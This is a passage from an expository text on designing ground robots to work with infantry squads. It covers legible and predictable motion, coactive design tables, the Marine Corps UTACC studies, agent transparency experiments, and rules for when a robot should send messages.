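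A wrong forecast can also put the robot in someone's path even when its sensors work correctly. Kitchen experiments have started to measure this. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) counted collisions between people and agents per dish delivered, and reports that its training method reduced them. In a squad, where collisions happened would matter more than how many there were, because blocking a doorway during an assault could be fatal, while bumping into a soldier behind a wall is a nuisance.

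A robot can limit the damage from a wrong forecast by preparing for the predicted action without fully committing to it. In one of Hoffman and Breazeal's simulations, the robot was holding a rivet gun while its partner consistently brought a part that needed a wrench. The robot soon learned to put the rivet gun away early. Even after 31 identical attempts, it did not fetch the wrench in advance, because the wrench was on the far side of the workbench and a mistake would have wasted too much time. The cargo robot could likewise move the medical kit to the top of its load when the rifleman runs through the gap, but stay behind the hedge until the rifleman turns left.

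## Behaving in ways the squad can foresee

While a cargo robot predicts what a rifleman will do, the rifleman is also predicting what the robot will do, usually from a quick glance. Messages and displays can help, but they take attention. Engineers can reduce the problem by designing the robot to behave as soldiers already expect. This usually makes the robot somewhat less proficient, because the behaviour people expect is not always the most effective.

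### Predictable, legible and explicable behaviour

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes predictable motion from legible motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what observers expect when they already know the robot's goal, and legible if it lets observers who don't know the goal work it out early.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, give the mathematics in full. Let C(ξ) be the cost that an observer expects the robot to keep low along a path ξ, such as the distance travelled. The most predictable path is the cheapest one, and predictability falls exponentially as the cost rises:

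predictability(ξ) = e^(−C(ξ))

Legibility depends on the observer's guess about the goal, based on the same kind of cost comparison that the robot used for the rifleman. The legibility score is the average probability that the observer gives to the true goal *G** during the movement:

legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(*G** | ξ up to time *t*) *f*(*t*) d*t* / ∫ *f*(*t*) d*t*

The weight *f*(*t*) is largest at the start, so early clues count most.

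Suppose the robot is carrying water across an open field. Two groups of soldiers are waiting 100 metres ahead, one 20 metres to the left of the robot's starting point and the other 20 metres to the right. The water is for the group on the right. The robot could drive straight there, or it could first swing out to a point 50 metres ahead and 30 metres to the right. A soldier watching it initially thinks both destinations are equally likely, and lowers the odds of a destination by about 10% for each metre of detour on the way to it.

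| Route | Length | Soldier's confidence in the right-hand group when the robot is 25 metres ahead | Confidence at 50 metres | Predictability, relative to the straight route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 102 m | 56% | 68% | 1 |
| Swinging right | 109 m | 68% | 88% | 0.48 |

The soldier is as confident at 25 metres on the swinging route as at 50 metres on the straight one. The swinging route is 7 metres longer and halves the predictability score. A soldier who already knew where the water was going might wonder why the robot was heading so far to the right.

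Exaggeration helps only up to a point. If the robot swung out 100 metres to the right, the formula would put the soldier's confidence at 97% halfway, but the route would be twice as long and a real soldier might well conclude that the robot was lost. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit how inefficient a legible path may be. They also note that exaggeration doesn't help when the goal lies between two others, because leaning either way would suggest the wrong one. In one of their examples, the most legible path passed closer to an obstacle than people would expect. For a squad robot, the equivalent might be leaving cover or entering somebody's field of fire.

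Both properties concern a single movement. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, and colleagues extended the idea to whole plans. They call a plan explicable if it stays close to the plan that people expect of the robot. If π is a possible plan and π_E is the expected one, the robot chooses the plan that minimises:

cost(π) + α × distance(π, π_E)

The distance could be the number of actions that differ between the robot's plan and the expected one, and α sets the most the robot will give up to avoid each difference. Suppose a steep bank lies between the robot and the footbridge. The robot's quickest plan is to carry half of the water up the bank and come back for the rest, which takes 30 minutes. The soldiers expect a single trip by a gentler path, which takes 36 minutes. If the two plans differ by three actions, the robot makes the single trip whenever α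 is more than 2 minutes per action.

Soldiers' expectations depend on what they believe about the robot. If they don't know that it can't climb the bank with a full load, they may expect it to drive straight up, and no plan the robot can carry out will match that expectation. The squad then needs an explanation or better training.

In the resupply example, the soldiers of 1st Squad heard the order, so they mainly need predictable motion and an explicable plan. Legibility matters more to people who did not hear the order, such as a neighbouring unit that sees the robot coming out of the trees.

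### What observers made of the movements

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the difference on 432 people recruited online. Participants watched slowed-down videos in which a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reached for one of two objects close together. Some first drew the path they expected and then rated how well the video matched it. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal.

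The legible paths revealed the goal sooner. They averaged 6.75 on a score that rewarded early correct answers, compared with 5.73 for the predictable paths and about 2.5 expected from random guessing. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the predictable paths 0.8 points closer to what they had expected. Both effects were small, and HERB's legible path matched expectations at least as well as its predictable one.

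To find out why, the researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach for the object, and got five different answers. One thought its large hand would knock over the other object if it reached straight ahead. Another expected it to move one joint at a time, and a third thought it would grasp the bottle from above. People know how a human arm moves but have to guess how an unfamiliar machine will. A squad that has never seen its robot cross a ditch also has to guess, and no formula can make the crossing predictable until the soldiers share some expectation of it.

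A second experiment, with 297 usable responses, tested how far to exaggerate the dot's path. Legibility rose with exaggeration, then levelled off. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a path. They were less confident about the goal when the exaggeration was most extreme than when it was moderate, and more inclined to think that the dot was heading for neither object.

These participants were watching a screen with nothing else to do, and knew there were only two possible goals. Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, also tried such motion in a physical task that people and a robot did together, and reports better performance and more trust and comfort. Other researchers have since found that plain movements can convey a goal just as well, depending on how humanlike the robot is. The distinction between the two properties is sound, but engineers would have to work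 with soldiers to find out how much exaggeration is best for a tracked cargo robot.

### Coactive design

Predictable motion is of limited use if a soldier can't see what the robot is doing now, or can't stop it when its next move is unwelcome. In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) propose a way to design for all three needs together. They start with interdependence, the relationships teammates use to manage what they need from one another. Some of these needs are "hard", because the job can't be done without them, as when a robot that can't open a gate needs someone to open it. Others are "soft", such as a warning that the ground ahead is slippery. Johnson and colleagues suspect that great teams often differ from good ones in how well they handle the soft needs.

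Each relationship creates up to three requirements:

- Observability means that teammates can see the relevant parts of one another's status, and of what each knows about the team, the task and the surroundings.
- Predictability means that each member's actions are foreseeable enough for the others to rely on when planning their own. Johnson and colleagues deliberately include legibility in this.
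- Directability means that members can influence one another's behaviour, through anything from a direct command to a warning.

All three apply in both directions, so the robot also needs to be able to observe the soldiers and predict their actions. A designer should aim for just enough of each, since too much information can be as harmful as too little.

Directability, the ability to stop, redirect or override a machine, can make up for some lack of predictability, but only if there is time to use it. If a soldier needs three seconds to notice a wrong turn, shout and have the robot respond, a robot moving at 2 metres per second will travel 6 metres in that time. That is acceptable in an open field but not when the robot is 5 metres behind a machine gunner. The *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018), a handbook from the research organisation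 MITRE, nevertheless treats directability as essential, because people remain accountable for what the machine does.

To find the requirements, designers fill in an interdependence analysis table. They break the job into small tasks and list the abilities each task needs. They then rate every team member twice for each ability, using colours:

| Colour | As the one doing the task | As a supporter |
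|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it alone | Could make it more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with complete reliability | Could make it more reliable |
| Orange | Can do part of it, but needs help | Must help for it to succeed |
| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

A row that is yellow for the robot and red for everyone else is a warning that the robot will sometimes fail and nobody can compensate. If a supporter's cell is any colour but red, the designer asks who must observe what, who must predict what, and who must be able to direct whom.

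### A robot in a Marine fireteam

The US Marine Corps applied this method in a research programme called Unmanned Tactical Autonomous Control and Collaboration (UTACC), which its Warfighting Laboratory began exploring in 2013. The programme aimed to build a machine that would work with Marines without adding to their mental load. *Unmanned Tactical Autonomous Control and Collaboration Coactive Design* (Zach, 2016), a Marine captain's thesis, adapted the table for reconnaissance by Marines with air and ground robots. Zach envisaged a system whose level of autonomy could change during a mission as the situation developed. This would make the system more flexible, but Marines would have to know its current level before they could predict anything else about it.

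The concept then narrowed to a single ground robot in a four-member fireteam. In *Unmanned Tactical Autonomous Control and Collaboration (UTACC) Immediate Actions*, Marine captains Wilcox and Chenoweth (2017) replaced the automatic rifleman with the robot and studied how the team would react to meeting the enemy. These reactions are a hard case for predictability because they happen within seconds and involve a lot of shooting.

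Marine doctrine sorts encounters with the enemy into types, and Wilcox and Chenoweth turned these types into a decision tree. The team first checks for an ambush, since that is the most dangerous type. If the ambushing enemy is within 50 metres, everyone immediately assaults the ambush position, because there is no time for another decision. If the enemy is farther away, the team returns fire and takes cover, and the leader then decides whether to attack or withdraw. If it isn't an ambush, the team checks whether both sides have met by accident, and then whether it has seen the enemy without being seen.

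For each step, Wilcox and Chenoweth compared three arrangements, with the robot, the team leader or another Marine performing the task and the rest supporting. The arrangements differ because information takes a different path when the robot spots the enemy first than when a Marine does. Here is a simplified version for a near ambush with the robot as performer. The tasks follow the thesis, but the ratings and requirements are invented:

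| Ability needed | Robot | Marines as supporters | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the shots | Green | Yellow | The robot must be able to hear or see a Marine's warning |
| Know where teammates are | Yellow | Yellow | Marines must be able to see when the robot has lost track of someone |
| Judge whether the enemy is within 50 metres | Yellow | Yellow | The leader must be able to overrule the robot |
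| Advance with the team | Green | Green | Marines must be able to predict its path, to keep it out of their line of fire |

Much of the robot's predictability comes from the drill. If the robot follows the same doctrine as the Marines, they can predict it in much the same way as they predict one another. Their predictions are most likely to fail near the 50-metre line. If the robot measures 48 metres and the Marines judge the distance to be 55, the robot charges while they take cover, even though both have followed the rule correctly. A safer design would let the robot start the assault only once it sees a Marine start, which would delay it by a second or so.

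The thesis is a design study and did not test a robot. Wilcox and Chenoweth deliberately assumed some abilities that robots did not yet have, and used a trained human fireteam as their benchmark. The tables therefore show what a robot teammate would need to provide, which is useful to know before buying one, but they do not show whether any robot could provide it. Fout and Ploski (2018), in *Unmanned Tactical Autonomous Control and Collaboration (UTACC) Human Machine Communication*, later applied the same three requirements to interface design and looked at what units above the fireteam would need to know.

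### Limits that make behaviour easier to foresee

The simplest way to make a robot predictable is to give it few behaviours. The Combat Causal Reasoner, the 2010 squad robot, had only six plays. But soldiers also have to know what triggers each behaviour. If a robot chooses among six behaviours using ten on/off signals, soldiers have 1,024 combinations to learn, so the triggers need to be few as well. Some commanders may want little more than this. In *Interdependence*, Marine captains Comstock and Krajewski write that commanders who ask for "more autonomy" are really asking for a machine that can do a single task repeatedly.

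As with plays and task networks, proficiency suffers when no behaviour fits the situation. Adding a behaviour for each new case restores some proficiency, but every addition gives the squad more to learn and makes the behaviours easier to confuse.

The robot also needs a default action, known to the squad, for when it is uncertain. Halting is often right, but a robot that halts in a doorway or in the middle of a lane through a minefield blocks everyone behind it. Following the team leader avoids this, but the robot may be unable to detect the leader if a failed sensor caused the uncertainty. The squad could learn two defaults (follow if possible, otherwise pull aside and halt), though probably not many more.

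The more readily the robot uses its default, the more predictable but less proficient it becomes. If it acts on its own judgement only when it is 95% sure, it will surprise people less often than if it acts at 80%, but it will spend more of the mission following or standing still. Soldiers who see an overcautious robot halt ten times for no good reason may also ignore the eleventh halt, when it has detected a mine.

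Limits on area and time work differently, because they rule out places where the robot could be. A robot that moves at 2 metres per second and has been out of contact for ten minutes could be anywhere within 1.2 kilometres, an area of about 4.5 square kilometres. If it has to stay in a corridor 100 metres wide along its route, that area shrinks to 0.12 square kilometres, less than 3% of the original. Soldiers still can't tell which side of a tree it will pass, but they know where to expect it and where they can fire.

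Such limits continue to work when communication fails, which is when soldiers most need them. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in an Army Research Laboratory paper on command and control, describe how communication between Marine units, ground forces and air support broke down in the 2003 Battle of Nasiriyah in Iraq. An A-10 attack aircraft mistakenly fired on a Marine unit, causing casualties. The people involved had relied on radio without briefing one another face to face. The paper's account of meaningful human control includes predictable technology, explicit rules of use, and precisely defined objectives and restrictions.

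A time limit can protect the robot's teammates too. If the order says that the robot will not approach the footbridge after 18:30, a sentry there can treat any later movement as suspicious. But a robot that is still 200 metres away at 18:31 has to delay its water delivery until morning, even if the path is clear. An area limit can also rule out the only dry route. The planner who sets these limits therefore decides how much the robot may adapt, often before anyone knows what conditions it will face.

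A boundary is also only as reliable as the robot's knowledge of its own position. If the enemy jams satellite signals, the robot may leave the corridor without detecting it. It could instead estimate its position from its wheels and cameras, and halt when the estimate becomes too uncertain. Halting this way again makes the robot more predictable but less likely to arrive.

### When an update changes learned behaviour

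All these measures depend on the robot continuing to behave as it did in training. Much of a modern robot's behaviour comes from machine learning, and retraining can change it in ways nobody chose. An engineer who edits a written rule can tell the squad what changed, but one who retrains a neural network may know only that it scores better on average.

A better average can still leave the squad worse off for a while. Suppose the old version of the robot fails in 10 jobs out of 100, and the soldiers know which ones and do them by hand. The new version fixes eight of those failures but introduces four new ones, so its success rate rises from 90% to 94%. As in the earlier comparison of two machines, a job done by hand costs 2 and an unwarned failure costs 20:

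| | Average cost per job |
|---|---|
| Old version, failures known | 0.10 × 2 = 0.20 |
| New version, before the squad learns about the changes | 0.10 × 2 + 0.04 × 20 = 1.00 |
| New version, after the squad has learned about them | 0.06 × 2 = 0.12 |

At first, the squad loses five times as much with the improved robot as it did before the update, because the soldiers still do ten jobs by hand, eight of them needlessly, and the four new failures surprise them. If they need 50 jobs to learn the new pattern, the extra loss is 40 units. After that, the update saves only 0.08 units per job, so it takes another 500 jobs to make up the loss.

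Good notice of the changes would avoid most of that loss. The developer could run both versions through the same recorded situations and list the ones where their behavior differs. The squad could then rehearse the most important of these before taking the new version on an operation. The list would be incomplete, because recordings cover only situations that somebody has already met, but it would be far more useful to a squad than a version number.

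Delaying updates until the squad has rehearsed them leaves known faults in its robots for longer. If the enemy has found a way to fool the robots' cameras, waiting a month for the next training period could be worse than any surprise the update might cause. A unit might therefore accept urgent repairs immediately and hold back general improvements. It would also need to keep its robots on the same version, because a soldier who has learned how one behaves will expect the same from another. This may be difficult in the US Army, which now trains specialists to adapt drones in the field.

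Robots that learn as they work, like the one in Hoffman and Breazeal's cart-building experiment, raise the same problem, except that there is no update to announce. Engineers can freeze learning once an operation begins, but the robot then can't adjust to a new teammate or to an enemy who has changed tactics. A compromise is to let it adapt small things, such as how closely it follows a particular soldier, while its plays, default and boundaries stay fixed.

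### Foreseeable to friends but not to the enemy

The enemy can also watch the robot. In *Mapping Meaning and Purpose in Human-Robot Teams*, Cappuccio, Galliott and Sandoval (2021) ask how designers can ensure that a machine's behaviour displays, conceals or misrepresents its objectives as intended. The mathematics of legibility applies to all three. Dragan extended it to deception, in which the robot moves so that an observer infers the wrong goal.

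The robot in the open field illustrates the drawbacks of each choice. Suppose an enemy scout thinks the robot is equally likely to be heading for either group of soldiers, while a friendly soldier who heard the order is already 95% sure that the water is for the group on the right. The robot could take two other routes. It could drive straight ahead between the groups for 50 metres before turning right, or feint by first swinging 30 metres to the left.

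| Route to the right-hand group | Length | Enemy's confidence in the true goal at 50 metres | Friend's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging right | 109 m | 88% | 99% |
| Straight | 102 m | 68% | 98% |
| Up the middle, then right | 104 m | 50% | 95% |
| Feint to the left | 129 m | 12% | 73% |

A legible route, which makes the vehicle's destination obvious early, helps the enemy far more than the briefed soldier, who hardly needs the help. Driving up the middle gives the enemy no clue to the destination and adds less than 2 metres to the straight route. The feint deceives the enemy, but it adds 27 metres and makes even the briefed soldier start to doubt. It also deceives friendly soldiers who never heard the order as completely as it deceives the enemy.

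Friends and enemies see the same movement, so the squad's advantage has to come from what it already knows. This favours telling the squad the robot's goal beforehand and then having the robot move ambiguously. The squad loses this advantage if the plan changes and the robot can't tell anyone, or if the enemy captures the order. Near its own side's weapons, the robot should probably make its movements easy to read again, because a nervous sentry's mistake is then a greater danger than an enemy scout learning where it is taking the water.

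Secrecy also doesn't last, because an enemy who watches the robot for several weeks will learn its plays, speed and side of approach, much as the squad did in training. The unit could vary some of these each day, for example by changing the side of approach along with the password. But soldiers would then have one more thing to remember, and anyone who missed the morning briefing would confidently expect the robot in the wrong place.

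A robot's default behaviours are the hardest to hide, because the enemy can provoke them. If the robot halts whenever it loses its radio link, the enemy can stop it wherever they like by jamming the link. Changing the default from day to day would make it harder to exploit, but soldiers need to know the default without thinking. A default that gives the enemy little advantage would be better, such as continuing to the next covered halt on the planned route and waiting there. The robot would then sometimes keep driving when stopping at once would have been safer.

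## Telling the squad what the machine intends without overloading it

A robot's movements can show soldiers where it is going, but not why it has turned back or whether it is on schedule to arrive before dark. It has to convey these things through words, signals or a screen, and a soldier attending to any of them is not watching the surroundings. If a message takes three seconds to absorb, six messages a minute take up 30% of a soldier's lookout time. A single message to all nine members of the squad takes up 27 seconds of lookout time in total. But if the robot stays silent, soldiers who don't know its plan have to keep checking on it, which also distracts them from the lookout.

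### Three levels of transparency

Transparency is how well a machine conveys its intent, reasoning, future plans and uncertainty to people. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a report for the Army Research Laboratory, proposed a model of what a machine should convey. They based it on the engineer Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which people perceive what is around them, understand what it means and project what will happen next. The Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model has three corresponding levels:

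| Level | What the machine conveys | Resupply example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, goals and proposed actions | Taking water to the footbridge by the ridge path |
| 2 | Its reasoning, and the constraints it considered | Rain has softened the lower track |
| 3 | The outcomes it projects, and how uncertain they are | Arrival at 17:50, with a one in five chance of being late |

A machine doesn't always need to convey all three. Chen and colleagues suggest that the proposed action and its projected outcome may be enough when time is short. A squad leader under fire needs to know that the water may be late, but the machine can explain the mud later.

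Chen and colleagues wanted transparency to calibrate people's trust in a machine, and did not expect it to raise that trust. Showing that a machine is unreliable, for example, should lower people's trust in it. They expected the extra information to increase workload because there is more to read, although a machine can offset some of this by calculating things such as the chance of success for the operator.

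### The Autonomous Squad Member experiments

The Army Research Laboratory tested the model with a simulated ground robot, the Autonomous Squad Member, that travelled with infantry. In the first experiment, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, asked 45 college students to monitor the robot as an icon moving along a fixed path on a map. Each student used one of three displays:

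- The first showed only the robot's current status. Four icons for its battery, mechanical condition, communications and perception turned green, yellow or red.
- The second added coloured zones for shelling, radio conditions and terrain, which helped to explain why the robot's status changed.
- The third also showed what the robot's status would be at the end of the route, and used fainter colours for zones that were uncertain.

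Over six scenarios, the students repeatedly answered questions about the robot. They also filled in questionnaires on trust and workload.

| | Status only | Status and zones | Status, zones and projections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to four questions that every display could answer | 78% | 78% | 76% |
| Trust before and after (maximum 77) | 54.6, then 52.7 | 57.2, then 60.7 | 61.5, then 60.1 |
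| Workload (maximum 100) | 38 | 37 | 41 |

The three groups differed significantly on the four questions taken together, but no pairwise comparison was significant. The second and third groups did about equally well on questions about the zones themselves, such as why the robot's status had dropped. Boyce and colleagues left those questions out of the three-way comparison because the first group's display had no zones.

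Trust rose only with the second display. The groups differed significantly in how their trust changed, but this is weak evidence that the projections did harm, because the third group began with the highest trust and ended with almost the same trust as the second. A different trust questionnaire showed no significant difference in how trust changed, and workload didn't differ significantly either.

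The extra information added no workload, possibly because people ignored it. When Boyce and colleagues asked which parts of the display were useful, 12 of the 15 students in the third group named the current status icons, and none named the projected ones. The students also had nothing to do but watch the robot, so any attention the display took was not needed elsewhere. Boyce and colleagues think the experiment is better treated as a pilot study because each group was so small.

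The next experiments gave participants a second task. *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen, 2017) had 60 participants monitor the robot while also looking for threats in a virtual environment. Of the four displays tested, those that covered higher levels of the model gave participants better situation awareness and more trust in the robot, with no difference in workload. *Agent Transparency And The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2016) also found no difference in workload. These results suggest that a well-designed display can convey more than a robot's status without making the job feel harder, at least for somebody sitting at a screen.

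*Bidirectional Communications in Human–Agent Teaming* (Wright, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2022) reports that people in the 2016 work rated the robot as more trustworthy and more humanlike when it conveyed its projections and uncertainty, although its reliability had not changed. Ratings alone can't show whether the higher trust was deserved. If people had trusted the robot too little before, the display brought their trust closer to what the robot could do. Otherwise, it led them to overtrust the robot.

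### Where more information helped and where it hurt

A better test is whether people accept good advice and reject bad advice. *Humans and Autonomy*, an Army review (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017), describes such a test by Mercado and colleagues. Participants used unmanned vehicles to defend a simulated base. In each of 24 scenarios, a software agent offered two plans and recommended the first. The recommendation was right in 63% of the scenarios, so anyone who always accepted it would have been wrong more than a third of the time.

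Participants made better choices as the agent conveyed more levels of the model. They accepted fewer bad recommendations and rejected fewer good ones, without taking longer or reporting more workload. These results are stronger evidence for transparency than the trust ratings, because general enthusiasm for the agent would have reduced only the mistaken rejections.

Findings on showing uncertainty are mixed. In a follow-up to the base defence study, showing it improved people's decisions, mainly by helping them reject bad recommendations, but did not significantly increase their trust. In the work with the squad robot, it had no benefit beyond that of the projections. Barnes and colleagues conclude that researchers still need to find out where showing uncertainty helps, and in what format. The results may differ because uncertainty is useful when somebody has a choice to make. The base defenders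 were choosing between two plans, while the students watching the squad robot could not change its route.

Superfluous information worsened participants' performance in another series of experiments, RoboLeader, in which an agent suggested route changes for a convoy. Participants supervised the convoy's vehicles while looking for threats all around their own. Short text explanations, however, made them less likely to accept bad suggestions. Their task resembles a squad's more than the base defenders' does, because looking at the display meant looking away from possible threats.

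In all of these experiments, each decision was independent of the ones before it, a limitation that Barnes and colleagues pointed out in their 2019 review. In a real mission, a soldier who misreads one message may base the next three decisions on a plan that the robot has already abandoned.

### Showing the robot's estimate of the human's goal

The original model covers only what the robot conveys about itself. But a robot that infers its teammates' goals can be wrong about those too, and they can correct it only if it shows them what it has inferred. If the cargo robot's display reads "Rifleman: fetching ammunition" when the rifleman is running to a casualty, the team leader can correct the robot before it sets off with the wrong load.

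*Transparency and Communication Patterns in Human-Robot Teaming* (Lakhmani, 2019) tested such a display in a simulated search of a cordoned area. The robot conveyed only its own decision-making to some participants, and also conveyed its prediction of the participant's decision-making to others. Lakhmani also varied whether the robot only gave information or asked questions as well.

People found the robot more likeable and intelligent when it asked questions, but they also missed more of the targets they were supposed to classify. This is a reason not to choose between designs by asking users which one they like. Responding to the robot also reduced the number of targets people identified correctly, but only when it conveyed only its own decision-making. Showing the prediction as well seems to have prevented this reduction, perhaps because people could see what the robot had assumed and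 so needed less thought to answer.

In the later study by Wright and colleagues, every participant saw both kinds of information. The robot searched the back of a building while the participant watched the road in front and reported people and vehicles. One panel showed the robot's current goal, priority and projected loss, and a second showed the same for its estimate of the participant's goal. Whenever a person entered the area, the robot asked whether it had correctly judged who they were and what they were doing. It accepted the answer without comment for half of the 32 participants, while for the rest it checked the answer and said whether it agreed.

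Doubling the traffic on the road, from about one arrival every 10 seconds to one every 5, affected performance more than the robot's style did, though style had some effect on response times and workload. Everyone worked with the second panel, so the study doesn't show whether it helped. The results do suggest that designers should worry more about how busy the soldier is when a message arrives than about how the robot phrases it.

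### Sending information before anyone asks for it

Good human teams also have to share information without overloading one another. *Adaptive Team Coordination* (Entin and Serfaty, 1999) proposes that effective teams under stress switch from explicit coordination, in which people ask for what they need, to implicit coordination, in which teammates anticipate the need and send the information first. They can do this because they share a picture of the situation and know one another's jobs. In the study, teams trained to make this switch improved significantly and did better than a control group.

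Green (1994), in *The Effectiveness of Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training on Team Performance*, describes a Navy experiment in which teams of five played the staff of a cruiser's combat information centre in two scenarios before the training and two after it. In some teams, the officer in charge periodically shared their own view of the situation with everyone, and the others then needed to report only what differed from it. The training improved performance, but Green found no conclusive evidence that the level of stress made a difference. Only six teams took part at the site Green observed, two of them as controls.

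A squad could use the same method with a robot. The back-brief before the squad leaves gives everyone the robot's plan. After that, the robot reports only deviations from the plan, so it can stay silent most of the time.

Researchers measure this kind of coordination with the anticipation ratio, the total number of messages divided by the number of requests. Suppose that on one resupply run the squad and its robot make 8 requests, send 8 answers and volunteer 8 other messages. The ratio is 24 / 8 = 3. On the next run, the robot volunteers its position at each halt, so the squad leader no longer has to ask for it. Requests and answers fall to 2 each, volunteered messages rise to 12, and the ratio rises to 16 / 2 = 8. The team sends a third fewer messages in total.

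However, a robot can raise the ratio just by sending more messages. If it volunteered 76 messages instead of 12, the ratio would be 40, but nobody would have time to watch for the enemy. The ratio can also be high because people don't think to ask questions. Wright and colleagues mention an experiment in which people guiding a robot through a congested area could ask about its status, but none did. Some misunderstood how it worked. A designer should therefore consider the number of messages and the quality of the team's decisions along with the ratio.

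The subject of a message may matter as much as who starts the exchange. Butchibabu (2016) studied 13 teams of four people who searched virtual rooms for coloured blocks and delivered them. Team members couldn't see or talk to one another and had to choose their messages from menus. On the two harder kinds of task, the five fastest teams had higher anticipation ratios than the five slowest, but there was no significant difference on the easiest task.

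Butchibabu also divided the volunteered messages into those about the team's next goals, such as where to find the yellow block it needed next, and status updates, such as "I am in Room A1". The fastest teams sent more messages about goals on the hardest task, and the slowest teams sent more status updates on the easiest. The first result is tentative because its p-value of 0.039 is above the study's stricter threshold of 0.017 for multiple comparisons. The comparison also doesn't show that the messages made the teams faster, since capable people may simply be good at both communicating and the task. Still, the finding gives a sensible starting point for a robot's reports, which is to prioritize messages like "ridge path blocked, turning back" over ones like "passing the second bend".

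### When an unprompted message is worth the interruption

A robot that reports only departures from its plan still has to decide which departures matter. It should speak when the expected benefit of its teammate's changed decision exceeds the cost of interrupting. Let *p* be the probability that the message leads to a better decision, *b* the benefit if it does, and *c* the cost of the interruption. The robot should send the message when:

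*p* × *b* > *c*

This complements the earlier rule on when to ask a question, which covers decisions the robot makes itself. Here the robot already has the information, but someone else makes the decision.

Take three messages, with invented figures. An interruption costs 1 unit during a halt behind cover and 15 under fire.

| Message | *p* | *b* | Expected benefit | During a halt | Under fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
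| There is a mine in front of you | 0.6 | 200 | 120 | Send | Send |
| I am taking the ridge and will be ten minutes late | 0.5 | 10 | 5 | Send | Hold |
| My battery is at 70% | 0.02 | 10 | 0.2 | Don't send | Don't send |

The mine warning has a *p* of only 0.6 because the soldier may already have seen the mine. The warning is worth sending even if the sensor is often wrong. If half of its detections are false and each false alarm causes a loss of 20 units through needless delay, the net benefit is 0.5 × 120 − 0.5 × 20 = 50, still well above 15. But repeated false alarms make soldiers less likely to act on later warnings, so *p* falls over time.

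The value of the message about the ridge depends more on timing. Sending it immediately, under fire, gives 5 − 15, a net loss of 10. If the robot waits for a halt, the leader has fewer ways to adjust and the expected benefit drops to 3, but the interruption subtracts only 1, for a net gain of 2. So the robot should wait. If 2nd Squad were planning to withdraw in ten minutes unless the water arrived, the message might have a benefit of 60 instead of 10. Its expected benefit would then be 30, and it would be worth sending even under fire.

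The robot can also combine small messages into one interruption. If a message must be worth more than 1 to justify an interruption, three updates worth 0.4 each don't justify one separately, but together they are worth 1.2 and do. The robot could save them for the next halt, provided that reading three takes hardly longer than reading one.

Verhagen (2022) tested a similar robot, which adapted what it communicated to time pressure and relevance. The study compared it with a silent robot, a transparent robot, and a transparent robot that also gave explanations, in two simulated search and rescue tasks. In general, people trusted and understood the robot better when it communicated, and the study found no evidence that this increased their workload.

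Estimating *p* and *c* is the hard part, because *p* depends on what the robot's teammate already knows and is about to do, and *c* depends on how busy the teammate is. Crude signals such as recent gunfire or a raised rifle would help, but a soldier who is listening intently looks much like one who is resting. A simpler design would let the squad leader sort messages beforehand into those the robot sends immediately, those it saves for a halt and those it shows only on request. This is somewhat less efficient, but soldiers can learn the three categories and know what to expect from the robot.

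The squad also needs to know what the robot's silence means. Chen and colleagues distinguish compliance, which is acting when a machine gives an alert, from reliance, which is taking no precautions when it gives none. A squad that expects to hear only about problems relies on the robot whenever it is quiet, but it may be quiet because the enemy has jammed its radio or because its mine detector has failed. A small light on the robot that stops blinking when a self-check fails would warn nearby soldiers without a radio message, though it might also help an enemy find the robot at night.

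### Speech, touch, gesture and visual displays

How much a message interrupts also depends on how it arrives. A screen takes a soldier's eyes off the surroundings, while a vibration on the left shoulder does not. Each channel also fails in different conditions:

| Channel | Noise | Darkness | Radio silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Gunfire can drown it out, even with a headset | Works | Works only within earshot, where the enemy may also hear it |
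| Touch | Works, though a running soldier may miss a weak vibration | Works | Can give directions from a stored route, but the robot can't send anything new |
| Gesture | Works | Needs night vision or a light | Works within sight |
| Visual display | Works | Works, but its glow can give the soldier away | Can only show information that it already holds |

Radio silence restricts communication the most because vests, headsets and screens normally depend on a radio link to the robot. Without that link, the robot can only signal in ways soldiers can directly see or hear, such as by moving or showing a coloured panel. A squad that expects to operate under radio silence should therefore agree on a few such signals beforehand.

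Signals sent by touch worked well in the Army's trials. Barnes and colleagues report a field experiment at Fort Benning, Georgia, in which soldiers on a reconnaissance mission responded faster and more accurately to signals from a vibrating vest than to traditional signals. Vests also helped soldiers navigate at night. Soldiers can quickly learn vibrations for "stop", "left" and "right", but not for the reasons behind a change of route. Vibration therefore suits the mine warning but not the message about the ridge, which has to be in words.

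Soldiers can keep their hands free by giving the robot spoken commands. Commercial speech recognisers tested in 2014 recognised 70% to 80% of commands when their vocabulary was small, but only about 5% when it was much larger than the robot needed, because more words sounded alike. Speech recognition has improved greatly since then, but a short list of distinct commands is still a good precaution against noise from gunfire and wind.

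Gesture was less successful. Soldiers rated an instrumented glove highly but controlled the robot more accurately with a tablet. The gloves were also bulky, and their wireless signals were a security risk. Barnes and colleagues expect gesture to be most useful alongside other channels. This seems right for squads because no single channel works in all the conditions they meet, and they already combine hand signals with voice and radio. But carrying several devices adds weight, and someone has to keep them charged.

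### One person supervising a swarm

The problem grows with the number of machines. Researchers estimate how many robots a person can handle from neglect time, which is how long a robot can work without attention, and interaction time, which is how long a person needs to deal with it. If each robot can work alone for ten minutes and then needs 30 seconds of attention, one person can look after about 20. For one person to look after 100, each robot would have to work alone for about 50 minutes.

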